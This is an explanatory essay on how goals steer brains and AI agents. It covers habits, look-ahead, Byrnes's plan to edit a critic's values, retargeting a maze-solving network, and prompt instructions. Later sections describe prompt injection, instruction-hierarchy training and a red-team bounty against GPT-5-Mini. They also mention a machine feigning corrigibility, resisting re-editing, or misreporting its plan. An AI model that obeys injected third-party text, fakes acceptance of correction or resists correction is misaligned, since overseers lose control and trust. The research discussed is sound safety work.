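Suppose that a woman who works at home often goes to the fridge for a snack. The reward comes when she eats, but the action that led to it, opening the fridge, came earlier. A critic can bridge the delay by comparing its predictions before and after each step:

δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is any reward that arrives during the step, V(s) is the future reward the critic predicted beforehand, and V(s′) is the future reward it predicts afterwards. When the woman opens the door and sees a yoghurt, the prediction jumps, although she hasn't eaten anything yet. The positive δ strengthens her tendency to open the fridge. The responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel δ.

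With enough repetition, she opens the fridge whenever she passes it, even after lunch. This is mapping control, because training has changed what she does in response to the same sight. The change is slow to make and to undo. Suppose opening the fridge has a learned value of 8 and walking past has a value of 0. Her housemate then stops buying food, so each visit is worth −1 in wasted effort. If every visit moves the learned value a tenth of the way towards −1, it will take 21 visits for opening the fridge to fall below walking past in learned value.

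It is unclear whether this counts as control by a goal. When she opens the fridge out of habit, her brain need not represent a snack as her goal, so there is no g she could change to stop herself. Herd hesitates to call it steering for a similar reason. But the trained mapping can also use fullness as a signal. With enough experience of opening the fridge on a full stomach, she could learn to open it only when hungry, and would then seem to be pursuing a goal.

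Psychologists separate habits from goal-directed actions by changing the value of the outcome. They might train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpleasant, and see whether the rat keeps pressing. Many studies have produced habits in rats by overtraining them, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to do the same in people. Similarly, *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) found that repetition made responses feel more automatic to the volunteers but did not make the responses less sensitive to the outcome's value. People may need weeks or months of practice, and overtraining doesn't always produce habits in animals either.

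Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn of the opposite error, in which weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Someone who still quite likes the food has a good reason to keep working for it. The woman's fridge habit is therefore a plausible example, but researchers have had trouble creating anything like it in experiments with people.

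### Look-ahead

A critic can also score imagined outcomes. In *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023), Herd cites AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. It searches through a limited number of moves and replies, then picks the move that leads to the best position according to its critic. Herd thinks people do something similar over a few steps. His evidence is introspection and recordings of dopamine neurons, which seem to signal the value of whatever option an animal is considering. He notes that researchers haven't thoroughly tested longer and more complex decisions.

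Suppose the woman is hungry and food is worth 10 to her. On the same scale, opening the fridge takes 1 in effort and going to the shop takes 4. The shop certainly has food, but she thinks there is only a 30% chance that the fridge does. When she is full, food is worth only 1.

| Plan | Hungry | Full | Hungry, and remembers buying yoghurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the desk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try the fridge, then give up | 2 | −0.7 | 9 |
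| Go straight to the shop | 6 | −3 | 6 |
| Try the fridge, then the shop if necessary | 6.2 | −2.8 | 9 |

If she looks only one step ahead, the shop scores 6 and the fridge 2. If she looks two steps ahead, trying the fridge first scores slightly higher than the shop, at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 − 1 = 6.2. When she is full, she stays at her desk without any retraining, whereas the habit took 21 visits to fade.

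Look-ahead is mainly output control, because the values determine which candidate action she carries out without changing her knowledge of what each action leads to. The values only rank the options, whereas a restriction would forbid some actions and a target would specify a state she must reach. The last column also shows that behaviour can change while the goal stays the same, since remembering the yoghurt alters her predictions but not her values. A critic may also exert input control if it determines which possibilities she examines. If shopping has always seemed a nuisance, she may never imagine going to the shop and so never calculate that it is worth 6.

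### Explicit goals

Once the woman decides to buy a snack, she can keep that goal in mind and work backwards from it. She must reach the shop before it closes, and for that she needs her shoes and keys, so finding the keys becomes a subgoal. Searching forwards takes much more work. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million sequences to consider. Working backwards saves effort when only a few actions could achieve each subgoal.

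The goal acts first as a target, because she keeps going until she has a snack. It also changes which knowledge she uses, which is mapping control. The shop's opening hours, which were irrelevant to her work, now determine when she leaves. Unlike a change made by training, this one happens at once and ends when she drops the goal.

In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) propose how the brain might do this. Herd is a co-author, so their account is not independent support for his. They define a goal as a representation that links an outcome the person cares about, perceptions she can use to estimate her progress, and a plan of action. In their account, three prefrontal areas are involved. The orbitofrontal cortex represents outcomes, the anterior cingulate cortex weighs them against drawbacks such as effort, and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex holds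 plans. These areas influence one another until they settle on a combination. The ventral striatum, deeper in the brain, then locks the combination in, and the prefrontal areas keep it active.

O'Reilly and colleagues argue that the brain values things differently before and after this step. While choosing a goal, people weigh costs and benefits cautiously, which may explain procrastination. Once they have committed themselves, progress towards the goal dominates. In the model, the dopamine signal is

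δ = Σ_k a_k · (P_k(t) − P_k(t−1)),

where a_k is how active goal k is and P_k is a learned estimate of how likely the person is to reach it soon. If the sight of the shop raises P for the snack from 0.5 to 0.8, the signal is 0.3 when the snack goal is fully active and only 0.03 when a_k is 0.1. Because this signal also trains actions, an explicit goal helps to determine which habits form. A walk to the shop that began as a deliberate plan can become something she does without thinking.

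They tested the account on a simulated rat in a maze with meat, water, sugar and vegetables at four coloured landmarks. A rat that needed both water and vitamins tended to choose water, because it had learned that the vegetables were bitter 80% of the time. The movement plan was always to approach a target, and a separate pathway specified which landmark was the target, so the same skill could serve any of the four goals. However, the researchers hand-coded how the goal was maintained and trained the rat's vision and approach skills beforehand. The simulation shows that the proposed parts can work together, but not that the brain contains them.

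Evidence that values change after commitment was limited in 2014. O'Reilly and colleagues knew of no direct test, but they cited monkeys that performed better at the second step of a three-step task than at the first step of a two-step task, though both steps were equally far from the reward.

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024), thirty volunteers filled a fishing net with crab, octopus or fish and received a reward only when it was full. Changing to another catch emptied the net. The volunteers stuck with their catch longer than a model that approximated the best choices. As the net filled, this tendency grew, and better offers of other catches lost influence on their decisions faster than bad news about the current one did.

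In a separate task, the volunteers had to report where pictures of the three catches flashed up. They located their current catch faster and more accurately, even though this earned them nothing. Volunteers with a stronger bias in attention tended to persist more, with a correlation of 0.50. This suggests that an explicit goal works partly by input control, although it doesn't prove that attention causes the persistence. Among 26 patients with brain damage, those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex overcommitted less and did better at the task. Holton and colleagues doubt that choosing and pursuing a goal are entirely separate phases, because if they were, people could never abandon a goal when circumstances changed.

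Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, an online account of how the theory has developed, allows for this by having the brain compare progress with its original estimates and give up on a goal when things go badly enough. In this account, the brain actively pursues only one goal at a time, usually for seconds or minutes, while longer projects remain in the background as context. The account leaves open how the brain plans something it has never done before.

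### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Hunger helps to select the goal of getting a snack, but something must make food rewarding. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, attributes this to a largely innate steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It supplies the rewards and other signals that train a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. The learning subsystem starts out knowing very little and builds a model of the world.

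The steering subsystem can respond to sugar on the tongue, but evolution could not have given it the concept of a corner shop. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors bridge this gap. Each one learns to predict a particular response of the steering subsystem from the concepts active in the learning subsystem. After a few visits to the shop, the thought of it predicts food and becomes appealing in itself. Similar circuits might explain why people feel shame in front of a colleague they admire, although "colleague" is not an innate concept either. One of these circuits acts as a critic by predicting how rewarding a thought is overall.

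A 2023 study cited in the essay found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put many specific instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. These findings support the idea that brains have many innate training signals. They are much weaker evidence for Thought Assessors, and according to the essay, Byrnes hasn't fully worked out the biology or the algorithms.

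Herd uses "steering" to include the critic and explicit goals, which are largely learned, whereas Byrnes's steering subsystem is the innate source of reward and does no planning itself. Someone could therefore change what a brain-like machine pursues by redesigning its rewards or by directly editing its learned critic.

### Is it enough to align the steering part?

Herd argues that aligning an AI system, which means making it pursue what people intend, is simpler if designers work on the part that steers it. Most of what a capable system knows is useful for many goals. If a small part determines which goal the system pursues, designers can direct that part toward something the system already understands, without specifying human values from scratch or correcting every behaviour separately.

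His main example is a proposal by Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. Byrnes imagines a person whose idol declares that the moon is wonderful. If this gives the concept "moon" a high enough value in the person's brain, moon-themed cards and trips to the moon become attractive too, because the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts. Designers could similarly raise the value of "human flourishing" in a machine that had learned the concept from language. They would find the activations that represent it, give them an extremely high value in the critic, and perhaps set all other values to zero.

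If the concept of human flourishing has a value of 100 and every other concept has a value of 0, a plan in which human flourishing has a weight of 0.6 scores 60. The machine would choose plans by this score, so a single edit to the values could redirect how it uses everything it knows. The idea is attractive because it offers the kind of output control that look-ahead provides.

The edit is this simple only if the critic makes the decisions. If someone set the value of snacks to zero in the woman's critic, she would stop planning trips to the shop, but her fridge habit would continue until further training weakened it. A machine with well-practised habits might likewise keep acting on its old values for some time after the edit.

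Setting all other values to zero might also stop the machine from recharging its battery, unless it worked out each time that recharging would eventually help people flourish. Byrnes thinks a real machine would need to attach value directly to such useful steps, as brains seem to. It would then value those steps for their own sake, and he can only hope that it would continue to value human flourishing much more.

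Designers also have to find the neurons that represent the right concept. Byrnes suggests looking for neurons that are active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but concedes that these might instead represent a person saying the words. If they did, and a plan to make more such videos scored higher than a plan to build a clinic, the machine would make videos. He proposes also checking when the neurons are active and what they connect to. Such checks would be harder for a concept like "I am being corrigible", meaning that the machine sincerely accepts correction. A machine that only pretended to accept correction would behave in the same way, so designers could not tell from its behaviour which activations to reward.

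The edit might also be hard to correct. Byrnes argues that the machine would not deceive itself into believing that people were flourishing, because it would judge any plan to do so by its current values. A reader commenting on the plan points out that the same mechanism protects mistakes. Someone who values a paper circle on the ceiling as "the moon" will see no benefit in switching to the real one, which is much harder to protect. By the same reasoning, a machine with the wrong concept in its critic would have reason to resist a second edit.

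Herd himself raises two objections to the plan. First, the system's values would only approximately match human values, and it is uncertain whether a powerful system that valued some of what people value, or other things as well, would be good for them. Second, the match might not last as the system kept learning and modifying itself. An argument by the researcher Alex Turner convinced Herd that a single, well-defined and dominant goal would remain stable, but Herd doesn't think the argument applies to several goals or to a concept spread across many neurons. Still, he wrote in 2023 that he had found no compelling argument that the plan would fail.

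Byrnes has since become more critical. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he writes that the plan has "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all". His main concern is that it clashes with continuous learning. As a machine learns more, its concept of human flourishing may split into several, and the original edit does not determine which of them it will then value. He also worries about the alternative of designing rewards modelled on human social instincts, because those instincts may work well only in agents that think at human speed and live among people of similar power. Aligning the steering part may therefore be the simpler way to give a system its first goal, but much of the difficulty returns when the system learns something new.

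### Do language-model agents have explicit goals?

Herd also argued in 2023 that agents built on language models already steer by explicit goals. Such an agent typically starts with an instruction to plan how to achieve a goal, then works through the steps one by one. He thought these agents were still bad at carrying out their plans, but by 2026 they could complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person hours.

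The claim is partly true. The agent's goal and plan exist as text, and changing that text can redirect the agent immediately, without retraining. But in O'Reilly and colleagues' model, an active goal also determines what the brain finds rewarding and therefore what it learns. A written goal does not normally do this, because the network's weights stay fixed while the agent works. The agent therefore avoids part of the stability problem, although notes it writes for itself could still change how it interprets its goal.

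Besides the text, tendencies the network acquired in training also steer the agent. They affect how it interprets a goal and what it does when the plan leaves room for choice. In the discussion beneath his plan, Byrnes described training on human ratings as a very small step towards systems driven by reinforcement learning. He expected the familiar worries about goal-directed agents to become more relevant as developers went further in that direction. Developers have since relied on reinforcement learning much more heavily. Herd warned that a language model may misreport its reasoning. The plan an agent writes down may therefore not be the one that determines what it does.

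## Maze-solving networks: finding and replacing an agent's target

If an agent can write down one plan and follow another, its operators need another way to find out what goal it is pursuing. They may also want to change that goal if they specified the wrong one, the agent learned a different one, or they have changed their minds. The AI safety researcher Paul Colognese suggests looking inside the agent. To reach its target reliably, an agent has to distinguish actions that lead there from actions that don't, so it must contain some information about the target before it arrives. Colognese calls this internal target information. Operators who could read it might stop a dangerous agent in time. If they could also overwrite it without damaging the agent's skills, the agent would be retargetable.

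### Where two simple agents keep their targets

Colognese works through two imaginary agents. One is a thermostat that compares the room temperature, T, with a fixed target, T*. It is a small neural network with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, T* − T)

h₂ = max(0, T − T*)

The thermostat turns on the radiator if h₁ is at least as large as h₂, and the air conditioning otherwise. With a target of 20 and a room at 17 degrees, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0, so the radiator comes on. The target appears as a constant in each unit, 20 in the first and −20 in the second.

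Even this target is easy to misread. If we double everything that enters the hidden units and halve the weights that lead out of them, the thermostat behaves the same, but its constants become 40 and −40. An overseer looking only at these would think it was aiming for 40 degrees. Colognese therefore suggests that the target information lies in the whole mapping from the agent's model of the world to its actions.

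The other agent is a mouse in a maze that contains a yellow star and a red gem. It uses a world model to predict where each possible sequence of moves would take it, scores the results with a value function and carries out the best sequence. The value function is

V = −(|m_x − s_x| + |m_y − s_y|),

where (m_x, m_y) is the mouse's position and (s_x, s_y) is the star's. The score is highest, at zero, when the mouse is at the star. No single weight represents the star as the target, but an overseer who had isolated the value function could try out different situations and see which ones scored highest. Colognese expects the hardest part to be finding such a function in a real network and recognising what it does.

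### Redirecting an agent whose objective is fixed

Both agents have a fixed objective, since nothing they encounter changes T* or the formula for V. We can still redirect them by changing their information about the world. If we add 3 degrees to the temperature reading, the thermostat will keep the room 3 degrees too cold, as it would if its thermometer were faulty and read 3 degrees too high.

Suppose the mouse is at (2, 2), the star at (5, 2) and the gem at (2, 5), with no walls between them. A step to the right leaves the mouse two squares from the star, and a step up leaves it four squares away. The next table shows two ways to make the mouse go up instead.

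| Intervention | Score for a step right | Score for a step up | Destination | Destination if the gem moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −4 | the star | the star |
| Set the star's position in the world model to (2, 5) | −4 | −2 | (2, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Make the value function use the gem's position | −4 | −2 | the gem | the gem's new position |

Changing the world model is input control. The mouse still targets the star but heads for the wrong place. Someone also has to maintain the false position, because the mouse would correct it if it looked at the maze again. Changing the value function replaces the target itself but requires editing the network's weights.

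A retargetable agent would need neither intervention. The thermostat could receive its target as a second input, like the reference value in a feedback loop. The mouse's value function could use the position of whichever object a separate variable specified, and changing that variable from "star" to "gem" would redirect the mouse without changing its weights. This is output control by target. An overseer could also find the target more easily, because much of the information about it would be in one variable. However, training might not produce a network with such a variable.

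### Retargeting a search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a 2022 proposal by John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, relies on trained systems having something like this variable. He suggests finding a trained system's general-purpose search process and its internal concept of what people want it to pursue, then making that concept the target of the search. He calls this retargeting the search.

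The proposal assumes that the system will have formed a usable concept of the intended target, such as human values or what the user intends, and that training will produce a search process that can work towards many different targets. The first assumption would follow from some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds that learn about the same world tend to arrive at similar concepts. If both assumptions hold, designers can set the system's target directly, even if training has given it a different one. They still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in the system's concepts than "human values". He does not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

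In the comments on Wentworth's post, Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, doubted the second assumption. Search takes much more computation than rules of thumb because the number of possible plans grows quickly with their length. Shah expected an efficient system to consider only a small fraction of these plans, so most of the work would be deciding which ones to consider. If the system generated only plans that suited its old target, a new target would only select the least bad of them.

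Wentworth replied that a search process can generate its own rules of thumb for new targets. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the distance to any destination is easy to calculate, and this distance can guide a search through the real maze. The mouse's value function uses the same shortcut, which works as well for the gem as for the star. Another commenter gave the counterexample of the chess program Stockfish. Its search could in principle pursue any aim, but the rules that make it fast are specific to winning. If its aim were to have as many pawns as possible, its stored endgame positions would be useless. A system might therefore pursue a new target, but much less competently.

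Wentworth also pointed out that people are retargetable to some extent. He described a colleague who, within a couple of years, had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, deal with neighbours' complaints about a party and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. Someone doing such work must constantly set new targets for the same search process. Designers would therefore have to replace only the outermost target and let the system choose its own subgoals. Otherwise, a mouse that needed a key to reach the gem could never look for the key. Shah accepted that a trained system could be built this way, but still expected most systems to depend more on skills specific to their training.

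Developers have since trained language models to reason at length before they answer. This doesn't settle the debate in Wentworth's favor, because a system can benefit from thinking longer without representing its goal in a form that someone could replace. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual account of his research strategy, still ends with retargeting the search. Before that, he wants to understand agency and abstraction well enough to develop interpretability methods that work reliably in new situations.

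### A network that learned to find cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Alex Turner, looked for targets inside a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. The network's input was an image of a maze, and its output was a move up, down, left or right, or no move. Reaching a piece of cheese earned a reward and ended the episode. In all 100,000 randomly generated training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right.

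When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues examined 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a square they called the decision square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was more likely to reach it when the cheese was close to the corner or to the decision square. A statistical model based on three such distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

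One of the three predictors was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. It helped predict the outcome even after controlling for the number of steps, although only the steps affect how long the walk takes. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, and that the network has several goals whose influence depends on the maze. An overseer who assumed a single target would have been wrong about the network's behavior in many mazes, whichever target she chose.

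### Moving the network's destination

About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds to the layout of the image. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 that seemed to track the position of the cheese. To check, they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from another maze, as in an interchange intervention. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different position, but in only 11% when it was in the same position. The channels therefore seem to affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

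The researchers then tried to choose the network's destination themselves. They set a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value, at the point on the grid that corresponded to the square they wanted the network to visit. The network often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated

P = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the network makes each of the n correct moves on the direct path to the chosen square. On 13 × 13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 over all squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

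These values are averages per step, not success rates. If the network had a 0.647 probability of moving correctly at each of ten steps, it would complete the path without a mistake 1.3% of the time. At 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time. The network could still reach the target after a detour, but P does not count those cases.

The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so the network's old tendency still influenced where it went. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the network more strongly than any edit did, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

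Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as retargetable, but moving the cheese signal resembles giving Colognese's mouse a false position for the star. The network may still be pursuing the cheese but have the wrong location for it. If so, the edit is input control and does not replace the target. It can send the network to a chosen square, but there is no reason to think it could make the network avoid cheese or explore as much of the maze as possible.

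Another experiment supports this interpretation. They recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations, the network usually behaved as if they had hidden the cheese. The same vector worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Adding the vector did not change how strongly the network pursued cheese, which suggests that the vector did not represent the cheese's value.

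A similar vector for the top-right corner is harder to classify. Mini and colleagues calculated it by comparing a maze with a version in which the path reached further into the corner. Adding the vector drew the network towards the corner, and they suggest it raises the priority of going there. It might instead make the network register an open path that does not exist. Subtracting the vector did not make the network less likely to go there, so they had found at most a way to strengthen the network's tendency to go to the corner.

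Colognese and a collaborator used probes to study networks from the same family. A probe is a simple model that learns to predict something, such as an object's position, from a network's activations. In the middle and later layers, the probes predicted the cheese's position better for the network trained to find cheese than for an untrained one. When the maze also contained a red gem, the probes predicted the gem's position about equally badly for both networks. Probes can therefore help to show which objects matter to an agent, but not whether it seeks or avoids them, because it needs an object's position to do either.

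### Doubts that a target can be isolated

Later work has not found the general search process that Wentworth's proposal requires. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) looked for one in a small agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simple open-ended environment. It found no goal-directed reasoning to retarget, but it did find goal-dependent reflexes that interventions could partly redirect. Changing the goal of such an agent is mapping control. As in the Stroop network, it can only select responses that the agent has already learned. Results from one small agent are weak evidence about systems that have to plan in unfamiliar situations, where search would be more useful.

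*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* (2024) notes that replacing an agent's goal requires knowing both where the agent stores its goal and how it would encode the new one. For Colognese's mouse, the latter means knowing which value of the variable stands for the gem.

Another researcher tried to isolate an objective by comparing an agent's weights before and after a change of reward. The researcher trained an agent on reward A until it had learned its environment well, then on reward B until it performed reasonably. If the second round of training mostly changed the objective, the difference between the weights after each round, W_B − W_A, should represent that change. Subtracting this difference from W_A gives 2W_A − W_B, which should produce an agent that avoids B.

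This would work for an agent with a simple enough objective. Suppose a mouse assigns one weight to being near the star and another to being near the gem, and training moves these weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The subtraction then gives (2, −1), so the mouse seeks the star and avoids the gem. In the real experiment, the researcher expected the subtraction to damage the agent's other abilities, and so trained the altered agent further on A. The agent still showed no sign of avoiding B, probably because the second round of training had changed its skills as well as its objective. Also, reversing a change in a network's weights does not necessarily reverse the effect on behaviour.

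The researcher suggested that averaging the changes from many rewards might cancel out some of the irrelevant changes. But there may be no single objective to isolate. An agent could consist of many rules of thumb that different situations activate, as the competition between cheese and corner suggests. It could also store only a pointer to something in its environment, such as a signal of how much reward it is receiving. The pointer would stay the same even if the agent's behaviour changed.

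Rajcic and Søgaard, who argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, tested whether a network's goal can be identified from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and trained another classifier to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because networks can achieve the same goal in many different ways.

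The two thermostats with constants of 20 and 40 illustrate the difficulty, since they have different weights but the same target. However, the small networks only sorted data points and did not act to bring about an outcome. The classifier also had to find a pattern shared by many separately trained networks, whereas Mini and colleagues examined one network's activations while it ran. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that a method developed on one agent will work on another, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular agent has no target to find.

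Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse that learns to find cheese might represent only that it is looking for something yellow. Whether its target is cheese or yellow things then depends partly on what its environment contains. An overseer could not tell which it is from even a perfect reading of the mouse's internal state, but could learn more by putting a yellow block in the maze.

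### A score for every outcome or a model of one

Part of the difficulty may come from looking for a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible situation. Colognese's mouse has one, but the essay *On Goal-Models* proposes that intelligent agents have goal-models instead. A goal-model is like a world model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. According to the essay, utility functions are "global but shallow", because they apply to almost any situation but usually depend on a few simple features. Goal-models are "local but deep", in the way that an architect may know in detail how the parts of an ideal cathedral fit together but be unable to say how much worse another design would be.

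The thermostat's goal-model is a single desired temperature. A goal-model could be easier to read and replace than a utility function if it used the same concepts as the agent's world model, but it would not specify how the agent should compromise. Suppose the mouse's goal-model shows it at the star with the gem unbroken, but the mouse can reach the star only by breaking the gem. The goal-model does not show which of the two matters more, whereas a utility function that assigned 10 to reaching the star and −3 to breaking the gem would favour going ahead.

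The essay connects goal-models with researcher Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control. Selection means comparing options and choosing the best, while control means repeatedly correcting one's course, like a rocket locked on to a target. The essay suggests that goal-models work best when the agent is already close to its goal. A student who dreams of running a large company is too far away to steer towards it, so she must first choose between plans by their chances of success. She may do so by asking which plan fits her idea of who she is, which the essay regards as another form of control. But people can protect such an idea by ignoring evidence against it, and an agent that tried to make the world match its goal-model might similarly distort its picture of the world.

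The essay calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and does not explain how to find a goal-model in a trained network. A reader's comment mentions an existing system that works without a utility function, the decision transformer, which is a network trained to predict the actions in recorded games. It can play reasonably well by predicting the actions in a game that the player eventually wins and then carrying them out. Someone can change its target by specifying a different outcome, without editing any weights. But it may not choose the actions most likely to produce that outcome, because actions that accompany an outcome in the recorded games do not always cause it.

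## Language models: goals written into the prompt

A language model can take on a new goal without any change to its weights, because the goal is written in the prompt, the input text that also contains the material to process. For example, a user can type "Translate this letter into French" and paste the letter underneath. If the user types "Summarise this letter" instead, the same network produces a summary.

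A language model receives both its instruction and the material to work on through one channel. A thermostat, by contrast, gets its target from a dial and its temperature reading from a thermometer, and the Stroop network has separate units for the task. The language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. In effect it computes y = f(g‖x), where g is the instruction, x is the material and g‖x is the two joined into one text. Chat systems insert markers to show who wrote each part, but these markers are tokens in the same sequence.

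An instruction in a prompt works only because of how the network was trained. A network that has learned only to predict ordinary text might continue "Translate this letter into French" with another textbook exercise. Developers train it further on conversations in which a helpful answer follows each request, and this teaches it to treat some text as instructions. An instruction then takes effect by changing the network's activations, but training has determined which texts the network treats as instructions.

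### What different parts of a prompt do

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer emails. The shop writes a system message, which the model receives at the start of every conversation. A customer writes that he bought a kettle 40 days ago, that it doesn't work and that he wants his money back. The system message could direct the model in several ways:

| Instruction | Effect | Kind of control |
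|---|---|---|
| "Disregard anything below the signature" | The model answers without using the older emails quoted there | Input control |
| "Reply in at most 50 words" | Longer replies are out of bounds | Output control by restriction |
| "Keep asking until you have the order number" | The model continues until it has the number | Output control by target |
| "Name the department that should handle this" | The model answers "returns" and does not write to the customer | Mapping control |

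These labels describe the operation requested in each instruction, not how the network carries it out. The text below the signature still enters the network in full, so "disregard" is only a request to filter the input.

Worked examples can select a mapping without naming it. Suppose a prompt shows a parcel of 3 kg with postcode 38 going to bin 1 and a parcel of 9 kg with postcode 71 going to bin 2. The next parcel weighs 6 kg and has postcode 24. The examples fit both the weight rule, which sends the new parcel to bin 2, and the postcode rule, which sends it to bin 1. The model may apply either rule, and one more example could show which one the author meant.

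Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the relevant ones to the prompt, which engineers call retrieval. If the shop's system retrieves an order record showing that the kettle arrived only 25 days ago, the record is just more input, and it may change the answer for this customer alone. The shop's returns policy affects more answers. If it sets a limit of 60 days from purchase instead of 30, it allows refunds for the kettle and everything else that customers bought between 31 and 60 days ago. Supplying knowledge amounts to choosing the mapping when it changes the answers to a whole range of inputs like this. Unlike a task unit in the Stroop network, a document can introduce a rule that nobody has used before, as long as the model can understand and apply it.

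### Whoever writes to the input can compete to set the goal

A serious drawback of the single channel is that any text that reaches a language model's prompt may change its goal. In contrast, opening a window changes the temperature that a thermostat reads but cannot change its target. The text in the prompt may come from the shop, the customer, the owner of a web page that the model consults, or the model itself if it saves notes for later. Engineers call it prompt injection when third-party text redirects a model in this way.

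Ignoring every instruction in third-party text would help, but it is not always clear what counts as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that no message is inherently an instruction or data. In its example, a system message forbids sharing project details outside an organisation, and the model then reads an email. The same email can be just information in one conversation and imply a directive to share the details in another. If the user writes "summarise this email", the email is data, but "do what this email asks" gives its sender some say over the goal.

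### Ranking the authors

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed the standard remedy, the instruction hierarchy. When instructions conflict, the model should prioritize the system message, then the user, then the results of tools such as web searches. OpenAI has since added a rank between system and user for the developers who build applications on its models.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy the i-th role, counting down from the highest. Then

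B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if this intersection contains any responses, and

B_i = B_(i−1) if it does not.

This is output control by restriction, with each role in turn narrowing the set of acceptable responses. Suppose a developer asks for at most 50 words and a user asks for 200 words in French. No response satisfies both, so the set stays as the developer left it. Taken literally, the rule discards the user's whole request, including the French. If length and language count as separate constraints, the model should write at most 50 words in French. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by ranking individual instructions instead of whole messages. It defines an instruction as the smallest unit of command that influences the model's behaviour. It also argues that a few fixed roles are too coarse for agents that deal with many sources.

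OpenAI publishes its own ranking in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has an authority level. Neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, so the model should refuse a request for help making a bomb. Defaults rank lower, so the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default policy against abuse. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) places the hard rules at "root" level and the defaults at "user" and "guideline" level. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives the order in an earlier version as platform, developer, user, guideline and, last, untrusted text.

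### Training a model to follow the ranking

A published ranking of instructions affects a model's behaviour only if the model is trained to follow it. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to do this. Each task paired a high-ranking instruction, such as to include the word "kiwi", with a blank space for a lower-ranking message. A second model filled the space with a conflicting instruction, tested it and revised it. A short program then checked GPT-5-Mini's final answer. The tasks were kept easy so that failures would reflect the conflict rather than a lack of ability. Some included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model couldn't do well by refusing too much.

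Across 16 tests, the average share of responses that followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score rose from 44% to 100% on an internal test of prompt injection, but only from 88% to 91% on a public one, and it stayed at 86% for conflicts between system and developer instructions. In ordinary chat, however, the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless requests, the model resisted conflicting instructions slightly better, but its helpfulness score dropped from 77% to 61%.

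Most of these tests use a fixed set of messages, whereas a determined person can keep trying. Guo and colleagues therefore offered 127 people a bounty for making the models break the ranking. Participants succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model, 11.7% with the retrained one, and 7.1% when a second copy of the retrained model also checked the answers. With the retrained model, only 0.4% of individual attempts worked, but people made an average of 52 attempts per task.

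### Tests of conflicting instructions

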